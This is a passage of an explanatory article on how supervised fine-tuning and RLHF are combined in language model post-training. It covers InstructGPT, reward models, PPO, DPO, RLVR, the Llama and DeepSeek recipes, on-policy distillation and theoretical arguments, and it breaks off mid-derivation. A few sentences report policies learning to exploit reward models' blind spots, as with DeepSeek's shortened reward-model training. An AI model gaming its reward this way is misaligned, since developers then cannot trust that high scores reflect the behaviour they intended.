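# Combining supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback in language model training

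## How the two training methods work and how they are joined

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) are two methods of training a language model to behave as an assistant. SFT trains the model to imitate example answers. RLHF trains it on its own answers, using scores from a second model that predicts which answers people would prefer. Developers usually apply SFT first and RLHF second. That order became standard after OpenAI described in 2022 how it had trained its InstructGPT model. Both methods are part of post-training, which is all training that follows a model's initial training on a very large body of text.

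That initial pass produces a base model. It has been trained only to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word), so it responds to any prompt by continuing it. The likeliest continuation of a question is sometimes an answer, but not always. An explainer by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 base model, which may continue "What is the capital of France?" with "(2 points)". The question resembles a line from an exam paper, where the number of marks follows the question.

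*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the InstructGPT paper, contains similar cases. When the researchers asked GPT-3 in French for a short story about a time-travelling frog, it produced three more requests for stories. When they asked about the purpose of a list in a piece of code, it replied with four multiple-choice options and no answer. They picked these prompts to illustrate the problem, and they add that GPT-3 does answer the code question about half of the time, so the base model can often produce the answer but does not do so reliably.

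Newer and larger base models behave the same way. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) prompts Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model gives the right name, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order, a gambling law and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made by post-training the same base model, names George W. Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops.

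### Supervised fine-tuning

SFT keeps the training task of the base model and changes the text. Developers collect prompts and pair each with a demonstration, an example answer that a person or another model has written. Training then raises the probability that the model assigns to the demonstration when it has the prompt before it. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y_1, \dots, y_T$ for the tokens of the demonstration, and $\pi_\theta$ for the model with its adjustable parameters $\theta$. The loss, which training makes as small as possible, is the negative log-probability of the demonstration:

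$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

If a demonstration has three tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9, each conditional on the tokens before it, the whole answer has a probability of 0.09 and the loss is 2.41. Most of the loss comes from the second token, so the next update will mostly raise that token's probability in that position. If the model already gave every token a probability of 1, the loss would be zero and the model would have nothing left to learn from the example.

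After enough such examples, the model responds to a question by answering it. But the loss measures only the distance from one particular text, not quality, so a good answer in different words counts as an error. Standard SFT has no way to mark an answer as one to avoid, a limitation CSET also points out.

### The reward model

RLHF requires a score for how good an answer is, and nobody can write a program that computes one for a request such as "cheer me up". Developers therefore train a reward model on human judgments. Raters see two or more answers to the same prompt and say which they prefer. The reward model is a language model whose last layer has been replaced by one that outputs a single score, $r_\phi(x, y)$, for an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$.

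A standard formula from statistics, the Bradley–Terry model, connects scores to choices. It makes the probability that a rater prefers answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$ depend on the difference between their scores:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r_\phi(x, y_w) - r_\phi(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The loss for one comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the choice the rater in fact made:

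$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}}(\phi) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x, y_w) - r_\phi(x, y_l)\big)$$

If the reward model scores the preferred answer 1 point higher than the other, the predicted probability that the rater prefers it is 73%, and the loss is about 0.31. If the scores are equal, the probability is 50% and the loss is 0.69. If the preferred answer scores 1 point lower, the probability is only 27% and the loss rises to 1.31. Training adjusts the scores to fit the predicted probabilities to the recorded choices as closely as possible.

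The formula uses only the differences between scores, so the zero point of the scale is arbitrary. Adding 5 to every answer's score would not change any prediction. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero point by shifting the scores so that their labelers' demonstrations averaged 0.

### The reinforcement learning stage

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions, and training changes the rule so that it earns more reward. Here the policy is the language model and the action is a whole answer. Lambert lists several differences from the textbook problem of an agent in a changing environment: the reward comes from a learned reward model, one prompt and one answer form a complete episode, and the score normally applies to the whole answer rather than to each token.

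Training looks for the policy that makes the following quantity as large as possible:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x, y)\big] \;-\; \beta \, \mathrm{KL}\big[\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big]$$

The first term is the average score of the policy's answers to prompts from a collection $D$. The second is the KL penalty, which is the average difference between the log-probabilities of those answers under the policy and under a fixed reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly the policy is penalized for moving away from the reference.

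According to *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), the penalty keeps the policy producing the kinds of answer on which the reward model is accurate, and stops it from collapsing onto a few high-scoring replies. InstructGPT used a $\beta$ of 0.02. If training has made each token of a 100-token answer 1.65 times as probable as it was under the reference model, the log-probability of the answer has risen by 50, and the penalty is 0.02 × 50, or 1 point of reward. That change increases the total reward only if it raises the reward model's score by more than 1 point.

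An answer is a sequence of discrete tokens, so gradients of the score can't be backpropagated through it to the model's parameters. Reinforcement learning algorithms instead use sampled answers to estimate how to change the parameters to raise the score. The classic choice for RLHF is proximal policy optimization (PPO). *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games.

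1. The current policy generates an answer to each prompt in a batch.
2. The reward model scores every answer, and the program subtracts the KL penalty token by token.
3. A further network, the value function, estimates how much reward to expect from each point in the answer onward. The gap between the reward obtained and the reward expected is the advantage.
4. A few small gradient steps raise the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lower the probability of tokens with a negative one.
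5. The program discards the answers, and the changed policy generates new ones.

The distinctive part of PPO is a limit on the fourth step. For each token the algorithm computes $\rho$, the probability under the policy as it now stands divided by the probability under the policy that generated the answer. With $A$ for the advantage, the quantity to maximise is

$$\min\big(\rho A,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A\big)$$

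where clipping replaces any value outside the range by the nearest end of it. With $\epsilon$ at 0.2, a token that had a probability of 0.10 and a positive advantage earns no further credit once its probability has passed 0.12. In a test on seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result 1, Schulman and colleagues measured an average of 0.82 with this limit and −0.39 with no limit at all. Those are results for robots, and the exact figures carry no weight for language, but they do explain why the limit is there: unrestrained updates can leave a policy worse than random.

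Clipping restrains how much a single update changes the policy, but many small, clipped updates could still add up to a large change. The KL penalty restrains this cumulative change, measured from the reference model.

### InstructGPT as the standard case

Ouyang and colleagues applied these pieces in three steps to versions of GPT-3 with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters. About 40 contractors wrote the demonstrations and ranked the answers. Most of the prompts for the later steps came from customers trying out an earlier InstructGPT model on OpenAI's website. The contractors had to write the prompts for training that earlier model themselves, because people seldom sent instructions to plain GPT-3.

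| Step | Training prompts | From contractors | From customers | What people supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 12,725 | 11,295 | 1,430 | A demonstration for each prompt |
| Reward model | 33,207 | 6,623 | 26,584 | A ranking of 4 to 9 answers for each prompt |
| PPO | 31,144 | 0 | 31,144 | Nothing beyond the prompts |

The demonstrations are less varied than the SFT figure implies, because contractors often wrote one instruction with several worked examples, and the researchers made multiple training items from each instruction by sampling different sets of its examples.

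The first step, SFT, ran for 16 passes over the data. The model was overfitting after one pass, as measured by its loss on held-out demonstrations, but further passes improved both its reward-model score and its human ratings. The team chose its final SFT models by their scores from the reward model, which predicts raters' preferences, so human feedback had some influence on these models too.

For the second step, the contractors ranked between 4 and 9 answers to each prompt, which produced 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. Pairs from the same ranking overlap heavily, and when the team shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, a single pass overfit the reward model. The team therefore processed all the pairs from a prompt together and averaged the loss over them. It used one reward model with 6 billion parameters for policies of every size, because training one with 175 billion parameters was sometimes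 unstable.

In the third step, PPO ran for 256,000 episodes in batches of 512, generating about eight answers for each of the roughly 31,000 prompts. The main version also added a term for ordinary pretraining text to the objective. Labelers preferred the resulting models to both GPT-3 and the SFT models.

These stages took far less computation than training the base model. For the 175-billion-parameter version, SFT took 4.9 petaflop/s-days (one petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at a quadrillion operations a second) and the PPO stage took 60, compared with 3,640 for GPT-3 itself. This agrees with OpenAI's announcement of the models, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), which put the figure at less than 2% of the computation used to train the base model.

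### What the SFT model does in the second stage

In the standard procedure, the SFT model stays in use throughout the RLHF stage, where it serves four purposes.

The SFT model is the starting point of the policy. PPO can only reinforce answers that the policy generates, and a policy that replied to questions with more questions would seldom produce anything worth reinforcing. The SFT model is also the reference for the KL penalty. A frozen copy of it stays in memory during training, and the penalty lowers an answer's reward more the further the answer is from what that copy would have produced. *NeMo-Aligner* (2024), a paper on a software toolkit for this kind of training, explains the penalty as a way to keep the policy from exploiting the "blind spots" of the reward model.

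The SFT model also generates most of the answers that raters compare. Rafailov and colleagues describe sampling pairs of answers from it as the usual procedure, and Ouyang and colleagues report that most of their comparisons came from supervised models and some from PPO policies. The reward model is therefore most reliable on answers like the SFT model's, which is another reason to keep the policy near it. The SFT model also usually provides the reward model's initial weights, with a new output layer on top. The PPO value function typically starts as a copy of the reward model, so all the networks in the second stage typically derive from the SFT model.

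InstructGPT departs from this scheme in two ways, which are described only in the paper's appendix. First, the final reward model started from a 6-billion-parameter GPT-3 that the team had fine-tuned on public language datasets. The researchers attribute this choice mostly to the project's history and found similar results when they started from SFT weights. Second, and more important for interpreting the results, PPO started from different SFT models than the ones the paper uses as its baseline. These models were trained with two passes over the demonstrations instead of 16 and with 10% pretraining data mixed in, and they also served as the reference for the KL penalty. InstructGPT and the SFT baseline are therefore separate branches from the same base model, so the difference between them is not purely the effect of adding RLHF to a finished SFT model.

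### Two related methods

Much of the recent evidence on combining SFT with a second stage comes from methods that replace part of RLHF. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, uses the same kind of comparisons but trains the policy on them directly. It rests on a mathematical solution of the RLHF objective that allows one to read a reward off the policy itself, as $\beta$ times the log of the ratio between the policy's probability for an answer and the reference model's. Call this reward $s_\theta$:

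$$s_\theta(x, y) = \beta \, \big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

Putting it into the reward-model loss in place of $r_\phi$ gives

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\big(s_\theta(x, y_w) - s_\theta(x, y_l)\big)$$

At the start of DPO training, the policy equals the reference, so every answer has a reward of zero and every pair has a loss of 0.69. Training lowers the loss by making the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one. DPO has no separate reward model, and its policy learns from a fixed set of pairs, whereas an RLHF policy learns from answers it generates during training. DPO still relies on SFT, because the reference is the SFT model whenever one is available. Otherwise, the inventors first train a reference on the preferred answers. Findings about DPO are therefore relevant to RLHF when they concern the preferences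 or the SFT starting point, and less relevant when they depend on whether the policy learns from its own new answers. The term "preference tuning" covers RLHF, DPO and other training on comparisons.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) keeps the reinforcement learning and drops the human judgment. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, gave the method its name. A program checks the answer, for instance by comparing a mathematical result with the known solution or by running code against tests, and in the simplest case the reward is

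$$r(x, y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the program accepts the answer} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Many RLVR systems replace PPO with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which needs no value function because it scores several answers to the same prompt against one another. The policy still learns from its own answers, as in RLHF, and *Hybrid-LoRA* (2026) describes an SFT model as the typical starting point. RLVR has no raters who might disagree and no fitted reward model for the policy to exploit, but it works only where a program can check whether an answer is right. RLVR studies can therefore provide some evidence about how SFT prepares a model for reinforcement learning in general, but little about tone, tact or other qualities that only a reader can judge.

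### Three ways of joining the stages

Developers can connect the supervised and the reinforcement learning stage in sequence, in alternating rounds, or within a single training step.

The sequential approach follows InstructGPT. SFT finishes before reinforcement learning begins, and the demonstrations then influence the policy only through its starting weights and the KL penalty. A sequence can have more than two stages, as with the Tülu 3 models, which went through SFT, then DPO, then RLVR. The contrast between Llama's rambling continuation and Tülu's two-sentence answer is therefore evidence for post-training in general, not for RLHF in the strict sense.

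When training alternates between the two methods, the model from one round generates the answers used in the next. Ouyang and colleagues note that a team can repeat their second and third steps indefinitely. Raters compare answers from the newest policy, a new reward model is trained on those comparisons, and a new policy is trained with that reward model. The aim is to keep training the reward model on the kind of answers it has to score. Other schemes also return to the supervised loss. In rejection sampling, which Lambert calls the most basic RLHF technique, the model generates several answers to a prompt, the reward model picks out the best, and ordinary SFT trains on those. Because this uses the supervised loss on examples chosen according to human preferences, the two methods become hard to separate. Lambert and colleagues observe that post-training since InstructGPT has moved towards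 multiple rounds of this kind, using several algorithms and both synthetic and human data.

The third design applies both losses at once. Each update follows a weighted sum,

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}}(\theta) + \lambda \, \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta)$$

in which $\mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}}$ is the reinforcement learning loss and $\lambda$ sets the influence of the demonstrations. They keep pulling on the policy for as long as training lasts, whereas in a sequence their direct influence ends with the first stage. Current examples come mainly from RLVR. *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025), a survey, describes a pipeline that begins with SFT and may then mix a small percentage of SFT updates into the reinforcement learning stage to steady it. *Boosting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Randomly Selected Few-Shot Guidance* (2026) goes further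 in economy and guides RLVR with only a handful of demonstrations. The nearest relative in classic RLHF is the extra term in InstructGPT's objective, which has the same form but puts ordinary pretraining text in the place of the demonstrations.

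## What developers say they combine them for, and the recipes they publish

Developers record their reasons and procedures in research papers, model technical reports, and system cards, which are safety documents issued with a release. These are good evidence of what a company did and hoped to achieve, but weaker evidence that a particular stage had the effect developers claim, because they seldom include a comparison with an otherwise identical model that skipped the stage.

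### The aims stated for each stage

For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues adopted three aims from earlier work. They wanted the model to be helpful (assist users with their tasks), honest (not fabricate information or mislead) and harmless (not harm people or the environment). They set these aims for the training procedure as a whole, and noted that it fits the model to the preferences of a specific group, mostly their labelers and researchers, and not to human values in general.

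In later reports, developers give each stage a different job. In the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), the phone maker Xiaomi describes SFT as a way to activate abilities the base model already has and to give its answers the desired format and style. Reinforcement learning is then meant to take the model beyond what SFT can achieve. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek began with a short SFT stage, largely to make the model's reasoning readable, and left training for helpfulness and harmlessness to the last round of reinforcement learning.

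Developers focus heavily on making answers readable and well formatted. Meta's team reports in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) that its early training data contained too many emojis and exclamation marks, and that the model apologized too much. The team wrote rules to remove or rebalance such examples, and used instructions about tone and formatting when generating new answers for SFT.

To reduce made-up facts, the same team at Meta followed the principle that post-training should teach a model to "know what it knows" rather than add knowledge. The team took a passage from the pretraining data and had Llama 3 write a factual question about it, answer the question several times, and grade the answers against the passage. If the answers were consistently informative but wrong, Llama 3 wrote a refusal. The team used the results to train the model to decline questions it could not answer.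 No human rater takes part in this process, although the team also collected a limited set of labeled examples on sensitive topics.

Meta had used both methods a year earlier to reduce harmful output. *Llama 2* (2023) describes how annotators first wrote prompts meant to provoke unsafe answers, together with safe replies, which the team used for SFT. After a few thousand such demonstrations, the team switched entirely to RLHF. When asked to write a scam email requesting $10,000, an early SFT version wrote one with a story about a robbery abroad, while the final RLHF version refused. This example illustrates the aim, but the two versions were several rounds apart, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of RLHF.

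### Why Meta added RLHF to SFT

Many members of the Llama 2 team initially preferred demonstrations to RLHF. Demonstrations provide a denser training signal, and these members considered reinforcement learning unstable. The team changed its view partly because it checked 180 examples and found that the SFT model's answers were often as good as the annotators'. More demonstrations would have added little, so the team moved its annotation effort to comparisons for RLHF.

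The researchers also argue that learning from demonstrations limits how well a model can write. Annotators vary widely in skill, and SFT trains the model to imitate their poor answers along with the good ones. Even a model that imitated perfectly would write no better than the best annotator. Comparisons avoid this limit because people can judge writing that they could not produce themselves. A reward model trained on these judgments learns to give poor answers low scores, and reinforcement learning then makes such answers rarer. The team adds that RLHF was cheap and quick for what it achieved. In the safety work, the model's replies soon became more detailed than what the average annotator wrote.

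The evidence for this argument is uneven. To show that the worst answers disappear, the team plots reward-model scores, which shift upwards from the SFT models to the RLHF versions. But RLHF trains the policy to raise scores of this kind, so the plot mainly shows that the optimization worked. However, the team also compared the scores with three annotators' ratings and found that they matched well overall.

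The Llama 2 team says that people "arguably" agree more when they compare answers than when they write them, and its figures suggest why it hedged. When three raters compared Llama 2 with other models for helpfulness, their agreement ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and was lowest when the models were close in quality. The helpfulness reward model also had trouble with close pairs. On Meta's helpfulness test set, it identified the preferred answer in 80.7% of pairs where the annotator had called one answer significantly better, but in only 54.7% of pairs where the difference was negligible or the annotator was unsure, which is little better than chance. The argument is therefore stronger for removing bad answers than for choosing between two good ones.

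### Repeated rounds in Llama 2 and Llama 3

Llama 2 used 27,540 demonstrations. The team had set aside millions of examples from other sources after finding that a smaller, cleaner set worked better. It then collected about 1.4 million comparisons, roughly 50 times the number of demonstrations. For each comparison, an annotator wrote a prompt, chose between answers from two versions of the model, and marked how much better the chosen one was.

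Meta collected the comparisons in weekly batches and trained five successive RLHF versions on them, repeating the process to keep the reward models accurate on the newest policy's answers. It trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety. It used the safety score if the prompt had been tagged as risky or if that score fell below 0.15, and the helpfulness score otherwise.

Up to the fourth version, the reinforcement learning consisted entirely of rejection sampling, meaning SFT on the highest-scoring answers. After that, the team ran PPO on top. Only the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, generated the samples, and the smaller ones trained on its selected answers, so much of the human feedback reached them through the supervised loss. The third version, trained only on samples from the second, became worse at writing rhyming poems, so the team began including the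 best samples from all earlier rounds.

Llama 3 went through six rounds, with DPO in place of PPO. Annotators again compared two answers, but they could also improve the winner, either by editing it or by prompting the model to revise it. This gave some prompts three ranked answers: the edited one, the chosen one and the rejected one. Each round then had three parts:

1. The team trained a reward model on all the comparisons collected so far, leaving out pairs of similar quality.
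2. The best current model generated between 10 and 30 answers to each prompt, and the reward model selected one. SFT trained on these answers, on synthetic examples for particular skills, and on a small amount of human-curated data.
3. DPO trained the result on the most recent comparisons. An extra term in the loss kept the chosen answers from becoming less probable and preserved their formatting.

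This recipe uses human judgments twice, to select the SFT examples and again in DPO. Models generate most of the text. For example, human annotations made up 2.4% of the multilingual SFT data, and the team generated more than 2.7 million synthetic examples for coding.

In the coding work, training the largest Llama 3 on its own answers did not help and could even make it worse. The team therefore used programs to check the code for errors and run it against tests, which the model also wrote, and kept about a million dialogues whose solutions passed. Around 20% of the solutions failed at first and passed after the model corrected them. The team used these checks to select demonstrations for SFT, before similar checks became a common source of reward in reinforcement learning.

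Meta did not apply every step to every skill. It left out rejection sampling for tool use because it found no gain on its benchmarks. For long documents, it made synthetic long examples 0.1% of the SFT data and used only short examples in DPO. Using only short examples in DPO did no harm as long as the SFT model already handled long texts well.

### Program-checked rewards and alternating stages

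Lambert and colleagues released the data, code and full procedure for Tülu 3, which uses SFT, then DPO, then RLVR, because they believed that training data and recipes matter most in post-training and are also what developers disclose least. The Allen Institute for AI kept the same order in *Olmo 3* (2025), using SFT, preference tuning and reinforcement learning to train one model that reasons at length before answering and another that answers directly. A separate experiment applied reinforcement learning straight to the base model.

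DeepSeek had started from that kind of experiment. Its R1-Zero model learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone, but its text was hard to read and mixed languages. For R1, the company went back and forth between the two methods:

1. SFT on a "cold start" set of readable worked solutions. DeepSeek describes the set as thousands of examples, while Lambert puts it at more than 100,000. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), an independent analysis, the set included R1-Zero outputs that human annotators had corrected, and its exact composition is unknown.
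2. Reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, with 16 answers to each question. An added reward for staying in one language slightly lowered performance, but the team kept it because people find such text easier to read. Every 400 steps, the current policy replaced the reference model for the KL penalty, so the penalty no longer tied the policy to the SFT model.
3. Rejection sampling from the resulting model, followed by SFT on about 800,000 examples. Roughly three quarters were reasoning problems and the rest general requests.
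4. A second round of reinforcement learning, which lasted 1,700 steps and combined program-checked rewards with scores from reward models for helpfulness and safety.

The team used the reward models only in the last 400 steps, because it found that the policy could learn to exploit them if it trained on their scores for longer. The table below shows some of the scores DeepSeek published after each stage of training. The AlpacaEval row shows a win rate judged by another language model, and the other three rows show the percentage of correct or compliant answers.

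| Test | R1-Zero | Step 1: SFT | Step 2: RL | Step 3: SFT | Step 4: RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions (IF-Eval) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| General requests (AlpacaEval 2.0) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 30.3 | 17.8 | 28.2 | 24.9 | 30.1 |

After the first SFT stage, the model followed instructions far better than R1-Zero but scored 19 points lower in mathematics. The team attributes the lower score to the small cold-start set. Reinforcement learning on reasoning problems recovered most of that loss. The final stage added 25 points on general requests and fewer than 2 in mathematics. On short factual questions, the finished model did no better than R1-Zero.

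The pattern fits DeepSeek's stated purpose for each stage. It does not show how much each stage was needed, because every stage built on the earlier ones and the table includes no run with a stage removed. In the final stage, R1 gained 17 points on Arena-Hard, a second benchmark that uses a model as judge. Part of that gain may reflect training on a standard similar to the test's, because the helpfulness reward model learned from the verdicts of another DeepSeek model, which was prompted in Arena-Hard's format.

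### Specialist models distilled into one

In a November 2026 talk, *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, Lambert (2026) judged that recipes had changed more in the past year than in the three years before. The new element is training several specialist models separately and then combining them into one. Xiaomi introduced the method with MiMo-V2-Flash to counter what it calls the "see-saw" effect, where training that improves one skill makes another worse.

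Xiaomi began with SFT on millions of examples, with answers written by its own specialized models. It then trained a set of teachers, most of them by reinforcement learning in a single area such as mathematics, coding, web search or safety. In the last stage the general model, called the student, answers a prompt, and the teacher for that area evaluates each token of the answer. The student's advantage for token $t$ is

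$$A_t = \log \frac{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{student}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})} + \alpha A_{\text{outcome}}$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before it, $A_{\text{outcome}}$ depends on whether the whole answer succeeded, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of that result. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.2 and the teacher gives it 0.4, the first term is 0.69 and training makes the token more likely. If the teacher gives it only 0.05, the term is −1.39 and the token becomes less likely. The first term is closely related to the KL penalty in RLHF, except that the teacher takes the place of the SFT model and matching it becomes a main goal of training.

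This method, on-policy distillation, gives the student a target for every token, as SFT does, but trains it on its own answers, as reinforcement learning does. Xiaomi's student matched or beat the best teacher on 8 of 12 benchmarks, although Xiaomi writes that it preserves the peak performance of the strongest teacher in every domain. On AIME 2025, the student rose from 89.3 to 94.1, against 93.9 for the teacher. In creative writing it fell from 90.1 to 86.2. In a test of web browsing it reached 45.4, while the best teacher, which was trained with SFT rather than reinforcement learning, scored 51.7.

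Other developers adopted the approach within months. DeepSeek trained more than ten specialists for *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), each by SFT and then by reinforcement learning, and replaced the mixed reinforcement learning stage of its previous model with distillation. *Motif 3* (2026) describes six teachers trained by reinforcement learning and a seventh, for software engineering, trained by SFT, all from the same SFT model. Its developers trained the teachers separately partly because some checking programs are much slower than others and rewards vary more in some areas. *Micius-Flash* (2026) uses four teachers. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) names two more systems with related designs, Nemotron-Cascade 2 and KAT-Coder-V2, and Lambert adds Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra and OpenAI's latest GPT models.

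### How much human feedback remains

SFT's place at the start of the recipe has hardly changed since 2022, but human feedback now plays a much smaller role in the later stages. The table compares the methods that five versions of the recipe used to judge answers that no program can check.

| Model | Who or what judged the answers |
|---|---|
| InstructGPT (2022) | Contractors, who ranked answers to about 33,000 prompts |
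| Llama 2 (2023) | Annotators, in about 1.4 million comparisons |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | For helpfulness, another language model, in 66,000 comparisons |
| MiMo-V2-Flash (2026) | A language model, using detailed rubrics and reference answers |
| DeepSeek-V4 (2026) | The model in training, using rubrics and a small set of human annotations |

Only the first two rows are RLHF in the strict sense. For R1's helpfulness data, DeepSeek-V3 judged each pair of answers four times, with the order shuffled, and the team kept only the pairs with a clear difference. This method has the same form as RLHF but uses a model's judgments instead of people's, so the results depend on how closely the two agree.

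DeepSeek stopped using this kind of reward model with V4, objecting that conventional RLHF requires extensive human annotation. Instead, the policy itself grades answers against written rubrics, and reinforcement learning trains it to grade and write at the same time. *DeepSeek-V4* reports better performance with only "a minimal set" of human annotations but does not give the number. According to Lambert, modern reinforcement learning normally relies heavily on language models as graders wherever programs cannot check the answer.

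People still contribute to these recipes. Annotators corrected some of R1's first demonstrations. DeepSeek's team wrote that for tasks without a reliable reward, it used human annotation to create supervised data and ran only a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning. For those tasks, human effort moved from reinforcement learning back to supervised fine-tuning, the reverse of what Meta had done with Llama 2.

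It is harder to tell how much human feedback goes into the leading commercial models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from September, devotes about one of its more than 70 pages to "Model Data and Training" and most of the rest to tests of the model's safety, honesty and abilities. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), from November, has a section with the same title. In its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI credits its work on "pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment", which could include demonstrations, human comparisons, both or neither.

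Lambert reproduces an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that post-training and reinforcement learning grow from 5% of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined computation in early 2024 to 55% in late 2026, while pretraining shrinks from 67% to 7%. The estimate does not cover whose judgments the rewards reflect.

### What a shared recipe can establish

Many developers use the same sequence, which shows that they find it workable but not that every stage is necessary. They learn from one another's reports, so their choices are not independent tests. Lambert notes that Alibaba's larger Qwen 3 models mirror the R1 recipe. The 2026 distillation recipes also draw on shared earlier work. Convenience affects developers' choices too, as in the separate runs for Motif 3.

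Gains credited to a training stage can also come from its data. For *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), DeepSeek kept a standard sequence of SFT, reinforcement learning and distillation, and put its effort into better tasks and training environments. It attributes essentially all of the gains it observed to those changes. Because the sequence stayed fixed, the result isn't evidence against any of the stages, but it does mean two developers can follow the same outline and get very different models.

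*Large Language Model Post-Training*, a survey by Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), similarly bases its conceptual claims mainly on archival research papers and uses recent system reports more selectively, to illustrate design patterns. Judging whether SFT and RLHF each contribute what developers say they do requires arguments about how the methods work and experiments that change one stage at a time.

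## Theoretical arguments for using both

In theory, each method makes up for a weakness of the other. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen answers that the policy already produces, so it works poorly until good answers are reasonably common. SFT can make them common enough. Reinforcement learning, in turn, favors answers that score well, whereas SFT gives every demonstration equal weight. RLHF's use of a reward model is harder to explain, since DPO can train the policy directly on the same human comparisons.

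### Why reinforcement learning needs a starting point

Suppose a policy produces a good answer to some prompt with probability $p$, and training samples eight answers, about as many as for InstructGPT. The chance that at least one of them is good is

$$1 - (1-p)^8$$

If $p$ is 0.0001, the chance is 0.08%, so only about one such prompt in 1,250 would give the algorithm a good answer to reinforce. If SFT first raises $p$ to 0.05, the chance is 34%.

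*Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) turns this into a general limit. It defines a coverage coefficient, the largest factor by which the best policy raises any answer's probability above its value in the starting model. If the best policy gives an answer a probability of 0.5, the coefficient is at least 5,000 when the starting model gives it 0.0001, but may be as low as 10 when the starting model gives it 0.05. Informally, the coefficient is the number of answers one must draw from the starting model before a high reward turns up by chance. Algorithms that deliberately seek out unusual answers can use fewer reward judgments, but the paper proves that they must still generate the samples, unless the KL penalty is so strong that the policy can barely move. The proof covers a simplified class of policies, roughly a language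 model in which only the last layer can change.

Rare good answers slow reinforcement learning for a second reason. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved that the expected update for a prompt shrinks towards zero when the rewards of the policy's answers barely differ, even if all the rewards are low. If good answers have probability $p$ and earn a reward of 1, and all others earn 0, the standard deviation of the reward is 0.01 at $p = 0.0001$ and 0.22 at $p = 0.05$. In a simplified model, they found that the time reinforcement learning needs grows at least with the inverse square of the standard deviation, which is 10,000 in the first case and 21 in the second. The time SFT needs grows only with the logarithm of the inverse of the standard deviation, which is 4.6 in the first case and 1.5 in the second.

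To rule out unlucky sampling as the cause, the team built classification tasks small enough to compute the exact expected update over all possible answers. Reinforcement learning still made very slow progress on inputs where the rewards barely varied, while SFT quickly reached the maximum reward. The team then ran PPO on text tasks. On NarrativeQA, which asks questions about passages of text, the model often continued the passage instead of answering before it was fine-tuned. PPO alone reached a test reward of 0.116, and PPO after SFT reached 0.544. Raising the learning rate and making sampling more random did not help. After a much shorter SFT stage, with 1% of the labeled inputs and 40% of the training steps, PPO reached 96% of the reward it achieved after full SFT.

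These were small models (GPT-2 and T5-base), and none of the rewards came from human feedback. The problem may be milder in RLHF, because a reward model gives graded scores. If it scores a slightly better answer above a bad one, the policy can improve in small steps before it produces a good answer.

The argument also doesn't require SFT, only a model that produces good answers often enough. DeepSeek's R1-Zero learned to reason without any SFT. In *Lecture 10* of a 2026 course on post-training, Lambert shows another run that started from a base model, and its reward rose over about a million episodes. Both runs used programs to check answers and assign rewards, on tasks the base model could already sometimes solve.

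### SFT as reinforcement learning with an unusual reward

SFT avoids the sampling problem because someone supplies the good answer. A derivation in Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, shows exactly how. The basic reinforcement learning update, called the policy gradient, averages over answers sampled from the policy and weights each by its reward:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\, r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\big]$$

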